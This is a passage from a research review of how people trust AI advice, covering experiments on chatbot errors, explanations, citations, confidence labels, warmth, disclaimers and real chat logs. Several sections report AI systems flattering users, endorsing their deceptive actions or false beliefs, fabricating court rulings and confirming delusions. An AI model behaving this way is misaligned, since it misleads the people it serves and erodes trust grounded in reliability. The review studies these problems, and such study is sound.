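The marking scheme explains part of the fall in accuracy. One question asked what Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Someone who had never seen the film could write "a car" and get credit. Someone who copied the AI's answer, a Fiat 500, would be marked wrong because she drives a Toyota, but would know no less about the film. Some of the correct answers without AI were probably vague or lucky guesses, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that people gave up something they knew because of the AI.

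The scheme also allows an estimate of how much people copied. Two of the eighteen recorded replies were at least partly right. In one, the turtle in *Momo* was green, which the researchers accepted. In the other, the team in *Bend It Like Beckham* wore white shirts, but with blue trim instead of red. Anyone who copied every reply would therefore have scored 6% to 11% on average, depending on how the coders marked the shirts. People with the AI and no stakes scored 7% to 11%, about as expected if they had copied nearly every reply.

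### Whether people became less willing to suspend judgement

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold of confidence people need before they respond. But people will also suspend judgement less often if their threshold stays the same and they become more confident. Someone who answers whenever she is at least half sure should say "I don't know" when she is 30% sure of a turtle's colour and answer when she is 76% sure. Confidence rose by about this much in Study 2, so the study gives no particular reason to think that the threshold moved.

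If using the AI lowered the confidence people needed before answering, they became readier to answer questions they felt unsure about. If it only made them more confident, answering was reasonable given what they believed, and any mistake lay in believing the AI. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to compare equally confident people with and without the AI and see whether those with it suspended judgement less often.

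Suspending judgement is also not always the better choice. In the conditions without stakes, there was no penalty for a wrong answer, so people who wanted to get as many right as possible should have answered every question. Those who wrote "I don't know" were admitting their ignorance, which is a good habit, but the experiment did not reward it.

When money was at stake, answering was profitable on average only if a person was more than 50% likely to be right. The results of Study 3 imply that people without the AI would have lost about three cents over the six questions, because they gave nearly as many right answers as wrong ones. People with the AI would have lost about 36 cents.

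### Stakes and unsolicited advice

Marcoccia and colleagues preregistered the prediction that higher stakes would increase suspension of judgement less when the AI was available than when it wasn't. The prediction failed in all three experiments that tested it. In Study 3, for example, higher stakes raised suspension by about nine points without the AI and six points with it, and the difference between those increases could easily have been due to chance.

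The researchers conclude that the AI and the stakes affected suspension of judgement largely independently. This is true in percentage points, but people with the AI suspended judgement so rarely that the result could hardly be the same on every scale. In Study 3, stakes multiplied the odds of suspending judgement by about 1.5 without the AI and by about 5 with it. By that measure, the stakes had more effect on people who had the AI, the opposite of what the researchers predicted. Either way, people with the AI still suspended judgement far less often than people without it.

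In Study 3, people also asked for the AI's advice less often when money was at stake, on 4.5 of the six questions rather than 5.3. Stakes raised accuracy from 11% to 16% among people with the AI but made no difference among people without it. So when no money was at stake, at least some people were accepting answers they could have improved on. Those who did better may have remembered the film, or they may have looked the answer up elsewhere, which the researchers did not record.

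In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically next to each question, as AI summaries now do in many search results. Suspension of judgment fell just as sharply as when people had to ask for the advice. This rules out one explanation of the earlier results, that the people who chose to consult the AI were the ones reluctant to say "I don't know". It also means that an answer on the screen can affect what people write even if they haven't sought advice or decided to trust anyone.

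### Whether people could expect the chatbot to be right

The main objection to reading these results as uncritical trust is that people may reasonably have expected the chatbot to be right. Someone whose chatbot usually gives her correct answers has good evidence that the next one will be correct too. If experimenters then secretly make a chatbot give wrong answers, she will be misled without having been unreasonable.

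In describing their methods, neither Shaw and Nave nor Marcoccia and colleagues mention telling participants how reliable the chatbot was. Shaw and Nave hid the instructions that made it give wrong answers. In the film experiments, participants never learned which model they were using, and the paper describes no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only the paid group in Shaw and Nave's third experiment learned during the task whether their answers were right.

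Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the advice can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But whether delegation is sensible depends on what a person has reason to believe about the tool, and participants couldn't have known that the researchers had picked questions it would get wrong. Their previous experience may even have given them reason to trust it. When the researchers put the same six questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on Monica's car but were often right about the rest. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether suspension would fall as far with an AI that is usually right. If it did, that would often be an improvement, because people would replace "I don't know" with correct answers.

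Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be rational, and on the deference view their participants may have done nothing wrong when they adopted an answer without checking it. This objection is weaker for their problems than for the film questions. Someone who has forgotten what Asenath's pet was can't find out by thinking about it, but anyone who is told that the ball costs ten cents can add up the prices. Shaw and Nave's participants could therefore have found a sign of error with some effort. That effort may not have been worthwhile for those without payment, who gained nothing from a correct answer except the satisfaction of being right.

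Some participants in the film experiments also had signs that the AI was wrong. One might clearly remember a red and white kit, for example, and read that it was yellow. If she was sensitive to such signs, she should have been more cautious about the AI's next answer. Marcoccia and colleagues could look for this in their data by comparing the later answers of people who had already caught the AI in a mistake with those of people who hadn't, but they report no such analysis.

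### Advisers that are always right or always wrong

An experiment can test the objection more directly by warning people that an adviser may be wrong and letting them discover how good it is. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Students answered 30 difficult questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Each question had two possible answers, and unaided students did no better than chance. After answering them all, each student discussed five with GPT-4.5 and could then change their answers. The instructions called GPT-4.5 "an advisor", without saying that it was an AI, and warned that it might not always be correct.

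In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student on a question she had felt unsure about. In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The adviser that had always been right persuaded 95% of the students in its group, the one with a mixed record persuaded 80%, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 61%.

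The students did respond to the record, then, but surprisingly, most of them still switched to the answer of an adviser that had just misled them four times. Jones and colleagues calculated that about 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were. A strong expectation that AI is reliable could explain some of the rest. Suppose a student's past experience of chatbots carries as much weight as seeing ten answers, nine of them right. After four failures, she would still give the next answer a 9/14, or about 64%, chance of being right. If she thought her own answer was 60% likely to be right before seeing the adviser's conflicting one, she should now slightly favour the adviser's, giving it about a 54% chance of being right.

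But the students' opinions of the adviser don't fit this explanation well. Those whose adviser had always been wrong were asked afterwards how often it had said wrong things, and their average answer was 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7. Many of them seem to have known that it was unreliable and found its last argument convincing anyway. This is closer to what the influence view predicts, although they could have judged the argument on its merits and found no fault in it. They weren't good at judging arguments, since the adviser did as well in the final conversation when its answer was false (82%) as when it was true (76%).

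Jones and colleagues found that an adviser's record affected students' reliance only when the students were told the correct answers. Across the experiments, people who received this feedback adopted the answers of helpful advisers 67% of the time and those of unhelpful ones 21% of the time. Without feedback, they did so 38% and 48% of the time, respectively. Reliance started high and fell only when people had evidence of errors.

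Without feedback, the student's acceptance of advice didn't vary with the adviser's reliability, but she had few signs of that reliability to go on, so this was not clearly uncritical trust in the sense defined earlier. The researchers had chosen the first four questions so that she was confident about all of them but right about only two. An adviser that was always right therefore agreed with two of her answers and disagreed with two, and so did one that was always wrong. She could tell them apart only by finding flaws in their arguments.

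For many real questions, users get little feedback on the AI's answers. A person who asks a chatbot about history or how to treat a friend may never find out whether the answer was right, and someone who takes its career advice may still not know years later whether the advice caused a bad outcome. A user's high expectations of the AI may be reasonable at first, but she has little chance to correct them if they are wrong.

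Jones and colleagues also compared the AI's advice with advice from other participants. People relied on the AI's advice 83% of the time and on the human advisers' 65%. This doesn't fit a simple version of the assurance view, which holds that a person's word should count for more because only a person can vouch for an answer. However, the human advisers may have argued less well, and one of them defended a correct answer with mistaken reasoning.

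### When people make too little use of good advice

Psychologists who study advice have long worried that people give it too little weight, a tendency called egocentric advice discounting. When people make an estimate and then see someone else's, they typically move only about a third of the way towards it, even when moving halfway would make them more accurate.

Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, measured how much people lose when they don't make the best use of advice. In two experiments, 89 participants watched a cloud of moving dots for half a second, estimated the main direction of the coherent dots, and rated their confidence. They then saw an artificial adviser's estimate and its confidence, made a final decision, and were shown the correct direction. Each participant worked with seven advisers in turn, for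 54 rounds each. One adviser was 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant, another was 20 points less accurate, and others differed in how confident they were or how well their confidence matched their accuracy.

The researchers compared each decision with the best one possible given everything the participant knew at the time. People adapted to the advisers, and advice generally made them more accurate, but they fell well short of the best possible decisions, particularly with the better advisers. In the second experiment, participants made the same errors even though they were given a description of each adviser's abilities and their own. So not knowing how reliable the adviser was can't be the main explanation for the errors.

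Zonca and colleagues found that people gave too much weight to their own judgement and confidence, and failed to apply what they knew about an adviser in general to each decision. *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (University of Milano-Bicocca, 2026), an account of the same research, compares this to telling oneself a little too often that an expert knows more "on average", but "not in this particular case".

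These people relied too much on their own answers, while the people answering the film questions copied nearly everything. Neither a general tendency to surrender to AI nor a general tendency to discount advice can explain both results.

One difference is that Zonca and colleagues' participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes two common explanations of why people discount advice. They may stay too close to their first estimate because it serves as an anchor, or they may favour it because they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. Both explanations apply only to people who have already made an estimate. If someone who has never seen *Joseph: King of Dreams* reads that Asenath has a pet falcon, she has no earlier answer of her own to favour.

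However, the adviser in Jones and colleagues' experiments talked most students out of an answer the first time it disagreed with them. The students had answered before the discussion and had been about 91% confident in the answers they discussed first. This adviser gave arguments, whereas Zonca and colleagues' participants saw only a blue line and a confidence level. Jones and colleagues found that conversations were much more persuasive than a bare statement of which answer was correct, which suggests that an adviser's reasons can overcome people's attachment to their first answer. The recorded replies about films contained hardly any reasons, but most readers had no firm answer to begin with.

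Reliance may also depend on whether people think they are better than the AI at the task. The participants judging the dots had seen them for themselves, and might well have doubted that an artificial adviser had seen anything more. But few people would expect to know more about minor details of films than a system that can apparently answer questions about anything.

The two kinds of mistake could therefore have a common cause, since in both cases people's knowledge of the adviser had too little effect on what they did with its answer. Zonca and colleagues' participants knew how good each adviser was but used this knowledge poorly when deciding a particular case, and Jones and colleagues' students deferred to an adviser they had seen fail. People mostly kept an answer they already had if they saw no reason to change it, and mostly took the adviser's if they had no firm answer or heard a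 good argument against their own.

This account needs a direct test, because the experiments differ in too many other ways. Researchers could use one set of questions and ask half the participants to answer before they see the AI's answer. They could also vary whether the AI is right 90% or 30% of the time, tell participants the true figure, and vary whether the AI gives reasons. If people followed wrong answers only because they expected the AI to be right, those told 30% should mostly not follow them. If the common explanation is correct, the figure should make too little difference in every group. People who answered first should rely too little on the 90% AI, and people who didn't should rely too much on the 30% AI.

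## Which behaviours of an AI system raise or lower trust

An AI system's manner, or anything it supplies along with an answer, can make people more willing to accept everything the system says, which lowers the criterion described earlier. Such a feature can also help people tell right answers from wrong ones, which raises d′, but only if the feature differs between right and wrong answers or gives people something to check an answer against.

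### Explanations and citations

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues separated these effects for explanations and citations in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). They gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from an invented AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some answers had a paragraph of explanation, some had three web links, some had both, and some had neither. Participants could open the links but had agreed not to search for themselves, and nobody told them how accurate Theta was.

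| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | d′ | Questions people got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +0.15 | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +0.10 | 51.5% |

The last two columns can be calculated from the published averages. Some d′ values are negative because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers tended to sound more plausible than its right ones.

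Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Links hardly changed how readily people accepted answers overall, but they improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones by about half a standard deviation. Adding an explanation to answers that already had links raised acceptance of wrong answers by about nine points and of right answers by about six.

Unsurprisingly, the explanations were a poor guide, because the researchers produced them by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, whether or not it was. If a system can explain wrong answers as well as right ones, its explanations have a likelihood ratio close to 1. But the explanations seem to have satisfied people. They wanted to ask a follow-up question about 65% of the wrong answers when these came without an explanation or links, and only about 28% when they came with an explanation. Explanations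 seem to have mattered more here than in the moral dilemmas discussed earlier, perhaps because people reading the dilemmas could supply the arguments themselves.

The links reduced acceptance of wrong answers even though people opened them only about a quarter of the time. If the links affected only the people who opened them, those people must have accepted wrong answers about 36 percentage points less often. They had a good chance of finding the error, because the links led to real and mostly accurate pages even when Theta's answer was wrong. Forty-five participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when a source contradicted it.

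Links also reassured people when the AI was wrong. After a wrong answer with links, people rated their confidence in their own answers at 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.9 after a wrong answer with nothing added. Some wrote that simply having sources made an answer more credible. If a chatbot cites pages that don't exist or that repeat its mistake, the links reassure readers without giving them a chance to catch the error.

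Asking for more explanation may not help much either. In a smaller study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT and then try again with follow-up prompts, such as requests to explain step by step or say why it might be wrong. People changed their answer in only 3 of 47 cases, but became more confident in 19 and less confident in 8.

### Contradictions and noticed mistakes

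Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. People accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so a contradiction was a reliable sign of error that readers could spot without knowing the subject.

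The comparison is weaker evidence than the one for links, because the contradictions arose by accident in three questions, which may have been easier to get right for other reasons. Still, it suggests a risk in making chatbots more fluent, because removing the contradictions without correcting the answers would take away one of the few clues that users respond to.

Noticing a mistake doesn't always reduce trust in later answers. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 187 people who used language models, most of them in Germany or Switzerland, about plausible but false answers. Among respondents, 49% said such answers had not changed their trust, 20% reported a slight loss and 31% a considerable one. Someone whose trust didn't change may have expected errors all along, so these figures can't show who was uncritical. They are also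 self-reported and may not match how people behave.

### Expressed confidence

If an AI system could detect when it was likely to be wrong, it could help people a good deal by saying so. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested how people respond to a chatbot's expressions of confidence. They showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and most versions expressed high or low confidence through a label, a percentage or the wording. The researchers assigned the confidence level at random, so it did not indicate whether the answer was right.

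On a five-point scale, people rated high-confidence answers as 0.15 points more accurate than low-confidence ones, and right answers as about 0.15 points more accurate than wrong ones. An arbitrary confidence label therefore affected their judgement about as much as the truth did. Giving the label some weight was reasonable, because participants couldn't have known it was arbitrary. The small effect of the content is more worrying. Few laypeople would notice that the wrong drug answer recommended a starting dose of 500 milligrams instead of 100, but more could be expected to notice that the wrong physics answer misstated Newton's second law, or that the wrong plant answer recommended watering a snake plant every day.

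Once the participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer made a detectable difference to their trust. Correctness had a large effect, with trust falling by 1.4 points on average when the answer was wrong. This fits Jones and colleagues' findings on feedback.

People also interpret confidence figures differently. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Even an accurate figure of 85% could therefore lead her to check too little.

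### How finely to mark uncertainty

Some parts of a long answer can be more reliable than others, so some developers mark uncertainty within it. Villavicencio and colleagues compared three ways of showing uncertainty. Their 192 participants answered hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini. One group saw no uncertainty information, a second saw a single score for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and a fourth saw the uncertain words shaded red. All participants could open links or search the web.

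People agreed with the AI system 67% of the time when they saw no sign of uncertainty and 73% when doubtful words were shaded. The shading raised agreement by about six points for right and wrong answers alike, possibly because people assumed the unshaded words were reliable.

The diagram of reasoning steps didn't change agreement, but it reduced checking. People opened links for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% when they saw no uncertainty, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. They were also less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have seemed to give people enough information to judge the answer without looking elsewhere.

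None of the displays made people detectably more accurate. Accuracy was 66% without an uncertainty display and between 62% and 65% with one. This may be because the uncertainty scores were poor, since the researchers deliberately didn't select for good ones and language models are often overconfident when wrong. The three displays also differed in where their scores came from, as well as in how finely they divided the answer. The shading used the probability the model had assigned to each word, while the other two used the model's own estimates of its uncertainty. A word can have a low probability because a synonym would fit equally well, so red shading may mark a word even when the model's confidence in the claim is high.

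Blanchard and colleagues describe 2025 research by Mark Steyvers and others, who adjusted the confidence expressed in a model's explanations to match the model's internal confidence. People then became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a 2024 experiment that Villavicencio and colleagues cite, the first-person wording "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement that there was some uncertainty.

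### Warmth

Making the tone friendlier tests the influence view more directly, because the content can stay the same. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, half of the 199 participants used a neutral chatbot. The others used one that gave the same answers with emojis and emotional words, opened with "Amazing question!" and ended by offering to explore the topic further. Participants could check anything on the web.

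The warm chatbot roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer (p = 0.030). It also nearly doubled the odds that they would agree with a right one, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth amplifies overreliance, but because the two estimates are so close, the simplest reading is that warmth made people more willing to accept answers in general. When the chatbot was wrong, its warmth didn't detectably reduce the number of questions people got right, perhaps because many of those who rejected its answer picked another wrong option from the remaining three.

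Neither the chatbot's warmth nor the correctness of its answers had a detectable effect on whether people checked them. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none, so most people seem to have checked or not out of habit. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check and more likely to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong.

Warmth in a human speaker might be a modest sign of sincerity. But the chatbot in this experiment was warm because it had been instructed to be, and it was equally warm about its right and wrong answers.

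Outside such an experiment, warm chatbots may also be wrong more often. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher reported in 2025 that training five language models to be warmer raised their error rates by 10 to 30 percentage points on tasks such as answering factual and medical questions. The warmer models were also more likely to endorse users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad. If developers' own methods for making chatbots warm have similar side effects, then warmth, which users treat as a reason to believe a chatbot, would be a slight reason to doubt it.

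Politeness may affect trust differently from warmth. Blanchard and colleagues list a 2025 experiment by Richard Pak and others, who reported that a polite chatbot made people less susceptible to its false answers in a difficult quiz. People may find it easier to doubt a courteous answer than an enthusiastic one.

### Agreement with the user

A chatbot can also please its users by agreeing with them. If it would endorse any opinion a user held, its endorsement is no better as evidence than the advice of a colleague who recommends ten milligrams for every patient. But a user who sees only the replies to her own opinions can't easily tell whether the chatbot would have agreed with her whatever she said.

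Myra Cheng and colleagues found in 2025 that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating somebody. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people received either flattering or less flattering responses about a conflict with another person. One experiment used a real conflict from each participant's own life. Those who received flattering responses became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more, rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again.

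These experiments couldn't measure discrimination, because the conflicts had no agreed right answer. They do show that people trusted the AI more when it agreed with them, which is consistent with Collins and colleagues' findings about expected claims. Participants responded the same way to the chatbot that supported their conspiracy theories. People are mistaken to treat agreement as a sign of reliability when a source adapts its opinion to the listener. This mistake also gives companies a poor incentive, because training a model on users' ratings rewards it for agreeing with them.

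### The organisation behind the system

A bank's customers might believe its chatbot because they trust the bank. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed 18 studies relevant to AI advisers that organisations provide for customers, patients or employees. They found little direct evidence about such advisers in real settings and say the effect of a branded interface is understudied. The experiments described earlier that changed an adviser's name compared people with machines, so they don't show how adding a company's name to the same machine affects trust.

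A name can give users a reason to trust a chatbot if the organisation has to answer for the chatbot's mistakes. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for its website chatbot misinforming a customer, although correct information was available elsewhere on the website. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. Decisions like this have much the same effect as the company guarantee discussed earlier.

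Marketing can make people less cautious. Blanchard and colleagues point out that a company that warns about errors may also advertise its system as reliable, which invites customers to assume that someone has already checked the answers. An experiment could show two groups the same right and wrong answers, one under a well-known company's name and the other under no name, and tell both groups how accurate the system is. If the group that saw the name still accepted more wrong answers, that would support the influence view, unless they took the name as a promise of compensation.

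### Disclaimers, highlighting and withheld answers

Several remedies aim to make people think before they accept an answer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three of them in an experiment with 400 people. Each participant answered two hard logic questions from the American law-school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again, with a small bonus for correct answers. The advice on the logic questions was right half the time.

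One group saw the advice as GPT-4o wrote it. A second group saw the same advice with a sentence reminding them to verify it. A third saw it with red and pink highlighting on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest. The fourth saw an argument for an answer but not the answer itself, so they had to work out which option it supported or finish the calculation themselves.

On the logic questions, people were right 36% of the time alone and 46% with advice, averaged over all versions. They would have reached 62% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the advice. Highlighting and withheld answers both made people reject more wrong advice. They also seemed to make people reject more right advice, though that change wasn't statistically significant. Only the disclaimer led people both to reject more wrong advice and to accept slightly more right advice.

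In the jar task, no remedy made people better at both following good advice and rejecting bad advice. Across all versions, people's estimates were off by 46% on average before the advice and 47% after it. The error would have been 29% if they had always used the better of their own estimate and the advice. Withholding the final figure made people ignore more of the bad advice, but on the most sensitive measure they also ignored more of the good advice. In some conditions, people gained more confidence when they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they had decided correctly.

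The disclaimer's success is surprising because the same sentence appeared under every piece of advice, so it couldn't show which advice was wrong. It may have helped by making people reread the problem. Rereading can expose a flaw in advice on a logic question, because the question contains everything needed to solve it, but people can't count jellybeans hidden in the middle of a jar. Each participant answered only two logic questions, and the experiment compared three remedies on two tasks, so this one success needs to be replicated.

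Other evidence on general warnings is less encouraging. Blanchard and colleagues found that such warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies they reviewed. In a randomised trial, the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how much medical students followed its diagnostic advice. In another experiment, a warning about AI as a source made people trust AI less in general but didn't significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims. Bo and colleagues themselves expect people who see a disclaimer under every answer to learn to ignore it.

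More specific warnings look more promising. In 2023 research described by Blanchard and colleagues, Ángel Cabrera and others told people what kinds of cases an AI system tended to get wrong. In three kinds of task, this helped people detect errors and decide when to rely on the system. With such a warning, people know which answers to doubt, so they can trust the wrong answers less while trusting the right ones about as much as before.

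### Why friction can fail to improve judgement

Friction is anything that makes advice harder to accept, such as a delay, an extra click or a calculation that people must finish themselves. It adds the same extra time or effort whether the advice is right or wrong. A delay doesn't give people the knowledge they need to spot an error, but it may lead them to decide that the advice isn't worth the trouble.

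Suppose people accept 80% of a system's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Their d′, which measures how well they tell the two apart, is about 0.59. A new hurdle makes them more reluctant to accept answers but doesn't change their d′. If it shifts their criterion by half a standard deviation, they will accept about 63% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Overreliance has fallen by a third, and researchers who reported only that would conclude that the hurdle was a success.

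Whether friction helps depends on how accurate the system is. On questions with two options, if the system is right half the time, adding friction would raise these people's score from 60% to about 62%. If the system is right 90% of the time, friction would lower their score from 76% to 63%. In many of the experiments described here, the AI system was wrong half the time, which made friction unusually likely to look useful.

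Bo and colleagues judged the balance by dividing the rate at which people followed good advice by the rate at which they followed bad advice. In the example, this ratio rises from 1.33 to about 1.57 even though d′ hasn't changed, so a higher ratio doesn't by itself show that people judge advice better. The disclaimer result is somewhat stronger evidence, because people accepted more of the good advice and less of the bad.

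Friction could still help people tell correct answers from wrong ones if they can find errors but don't usually look. This may have been true of Shaw and Nave's reasoning problems, where people became more selective when they received payment and feedback. For a question about an unfamiliar drug, a link to a dosing table would probably help more than a delay.

### What developers say they want

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules for how their models should treat users' judgement. In the constitution for its Claude models, released in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to express as much confidence as the evidence warrants, avoid flattery and encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. Anthropic accepts that people often depend on sources they can't check, such as a good doctor or an encyclopedia, but says this trust is appropriate only if the source is reliable and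 the trust is sensitive to that reliability. This aim is roughly the opposite of uncritical trust as defined in this report.

OpenAI has revised its Model Spec, the rules for its models, several times since 2024. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI told its models to express uncertainty where it mattered, not to flatter users or always agree with them, and never to steer users in pursuit of the model's own agenda.

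The rules against flattery fit the evidence, since people placed more trust in models that flattered them and judged their own conduct less critically. The rules on uncertainty are sound but may achieve little by themselves, because even conscientious hedging can fail to help users if it doesn't match the model's errors or if users take "85% confident" to mean that the answer has passed a check. Explanations are harder to deal with. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that they could lead people to accept more of a model's mistakes, even though honestly explaining every answer would seem to respect users' reasoning.

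Both companies have published ways of testing for flattery. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, reported how often the model gave sycophantic replies. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which one AI model holds test conversations with another and a third grades the transcripts for traits including sycophancy. These tests can show whether a model follows the rule against flattery, because the rule is about what the model writes. Anthropic's aim that trust should be sensitive to reliability also depends on what users do. To test it, an evaluator would have to show people a mixture of the model's right and wrong answers and measure how well people could tell which were right, as Kim and colleagues did with Theta.

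## Trust in everyday conversations and in decisions

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose the questions and decided how often the AI system would be wrong. Outside the laboratory, people ask about things that matter to them, can look for answers elsewhere, and may act on the AI's answer days later. Researchers have begun to study this everyday use by analysing records of real conversations and asking people afterwards what they did. But these studies seldom establish which of the AI's answers were right, so they usually can't measure discrimination as the laboratory studies do.

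### What users write after an answer

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message. The pairs came from two collections of English-language conversations. ShareChat contains conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity that people had shared publicly, and WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to have them recorded. Neither group is necessarily typical of chatbot users.

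A language model sorted the users' messages into four categories. *Checking* meant asking for evidence or confirmation, as in "Are you sure?", and *challenging* meant disputing the answer or offering a correction. *Accepting* meant carrying on without doing either. The fourth category covered messages that didn't respond to any checkable claim or recommendation. Excluding these left 368,644 pairs, and users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of them.

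One person reviewed 650 messages without seeing the model's labels, and agreed with 89% of the checking labels, 92% of the challenging labels and 81% of the accepting labels. In this reviewer's opinion, then, about a fifth of the "accepting" messages were either checks and challenges or messages that shouldn't have counted. Both kinds of mistake make the published figure too low. A rough calculation from the review gives a true share of about 29% to 44%. But no second person labelled the same messages, so nobody knows how often two careful readers would agree.

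Chat logs don't record what users believe or do elsewhere, so accepting an answer, in this sense, is also much weaker than believing it. A father who asks how to get his son to swallow a medicine counts as accepting the dose he was given, even if he first confirmed it in the leaflet. If he closes the chat to call a pharmacist instead, no message follows the answer, so it is left out of the data. Checking is also ambiguous, because a user who asks "Are you sure?" gets her confirmation from the system she doubts.

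Even a perfect measurement of how often users challenge answers would not show whether they were uncritical. Someone who challenges 29% of answers may be challenging correct ones, while someone who challenges only 5% may be catching every mistake. Researchers would have to check a sample of the answers for accuracy and compare how often users questioned the correct and incorrect ones.

### Claims of authority and links

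Biswas and Lin also searched the answers for language that invoked an outside authority, such as "research suggests". They found it in 31.9% of the 368,644 answers, but only 1.33% contained an explicit web address. Mentioning an official notice makes an answer sound verified, but without a link the user can't easily check it. In the controlled experiment by Kim and colleagues, access to sources helped people reject wrong answers. The danger is greatest when the authority doesn't exist. In 2023, a US federal court sanctioned lawyers who had submitted fictitious court rulings generated by an AI system.

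The gap between the two figures is probably smaller than it looks. A reviewer read about 20 of the answers flagged for invoking authority and found that only 67% did so. Applying that rate to all the flagged answers would lower the 31.9% to about 21%. The collections also omit some of what users saw. Only 0.5% of Perplexity's recorded answers contain a web address, although Perplexity, a search tool, normally displays its sources. The exports from ChatGPT and Gemini have no comparable field for sources.

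Biswas and Lin found that users checked answers slightly more when the answers invoked authority. After adjustments for topic, length and model, the ratio of checking to accepting was 18% higher for these answers than for others, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 7% higher. Users also challenged confidently worded answers slightly more, but confident wording made no clear difference to checking. The results for authority count a little against the influence view, since one would expect less checking if claims of authority put users off asking questions. However, chatbots may cite research more often on disputed subjects, where users are already more sceptical.

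Users don't seem to have become much more suspicious of a chatbot after challenging one of its answers. They challenged the next answer 34.6% of the time after a challenge, compared with 10.1% after accepting an answer, but most of this difference arose because some conversations contained many more challenges than others. When Biswas and Lin shuffled the messages within each conversation, about 18 points of the 25-point gap remained, so the order of messages accounted for only about six. Some of those six points may come from users repeating an objection that the chatbot had failed to address. Users also had less reason to become suspicious if the chatbot corrected itself after a challenge.

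### Users who treat the assistant as an authority

Conversations can also contain more direct signs of deference, such as a user telling the chatbot it knows better than she does. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such signs in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. Language models rated the conversations so that the researchers could report general patterns without publishing anyone's messages.

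The researchers call it *authority projection* when a user treats the assistant as a source of superior or definitive guidance. In the mild form, a user might say "you're the expert on this". In the moderate form, she regularly places the assistant's judgement above her own, and in the severe form she explicitly submits to it. On the deference view, the mild form is not a fault if Claude is reliable on the subject. Sharma and colleagues accept this and treat authority projection only as something that might make harm more likely.

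*Reality distortion potential* is the risk that a conversation will give the user false beliefs. The researchers rate a conversation severe if Claude confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information. The rating depends only on what Claude wrote, so they looked separately for signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, such as saying "you've opened my eyes" or deciding to end a relationship because of that belief.

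| What the language model looked for | Share of all conversations | About one in |
|---|---|---|
| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% | 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 2,100 |
| Severe authority projection | 0.026% | 3,900 |

The last rate comes from The Decoder, a technology news site. The researchers also looked for adopted beliefs in conversations with moderate potential, so the second row isn't a subset of the first. The rates therefore don't show that about 60% of users believed Claude when it confirmed a delusion.

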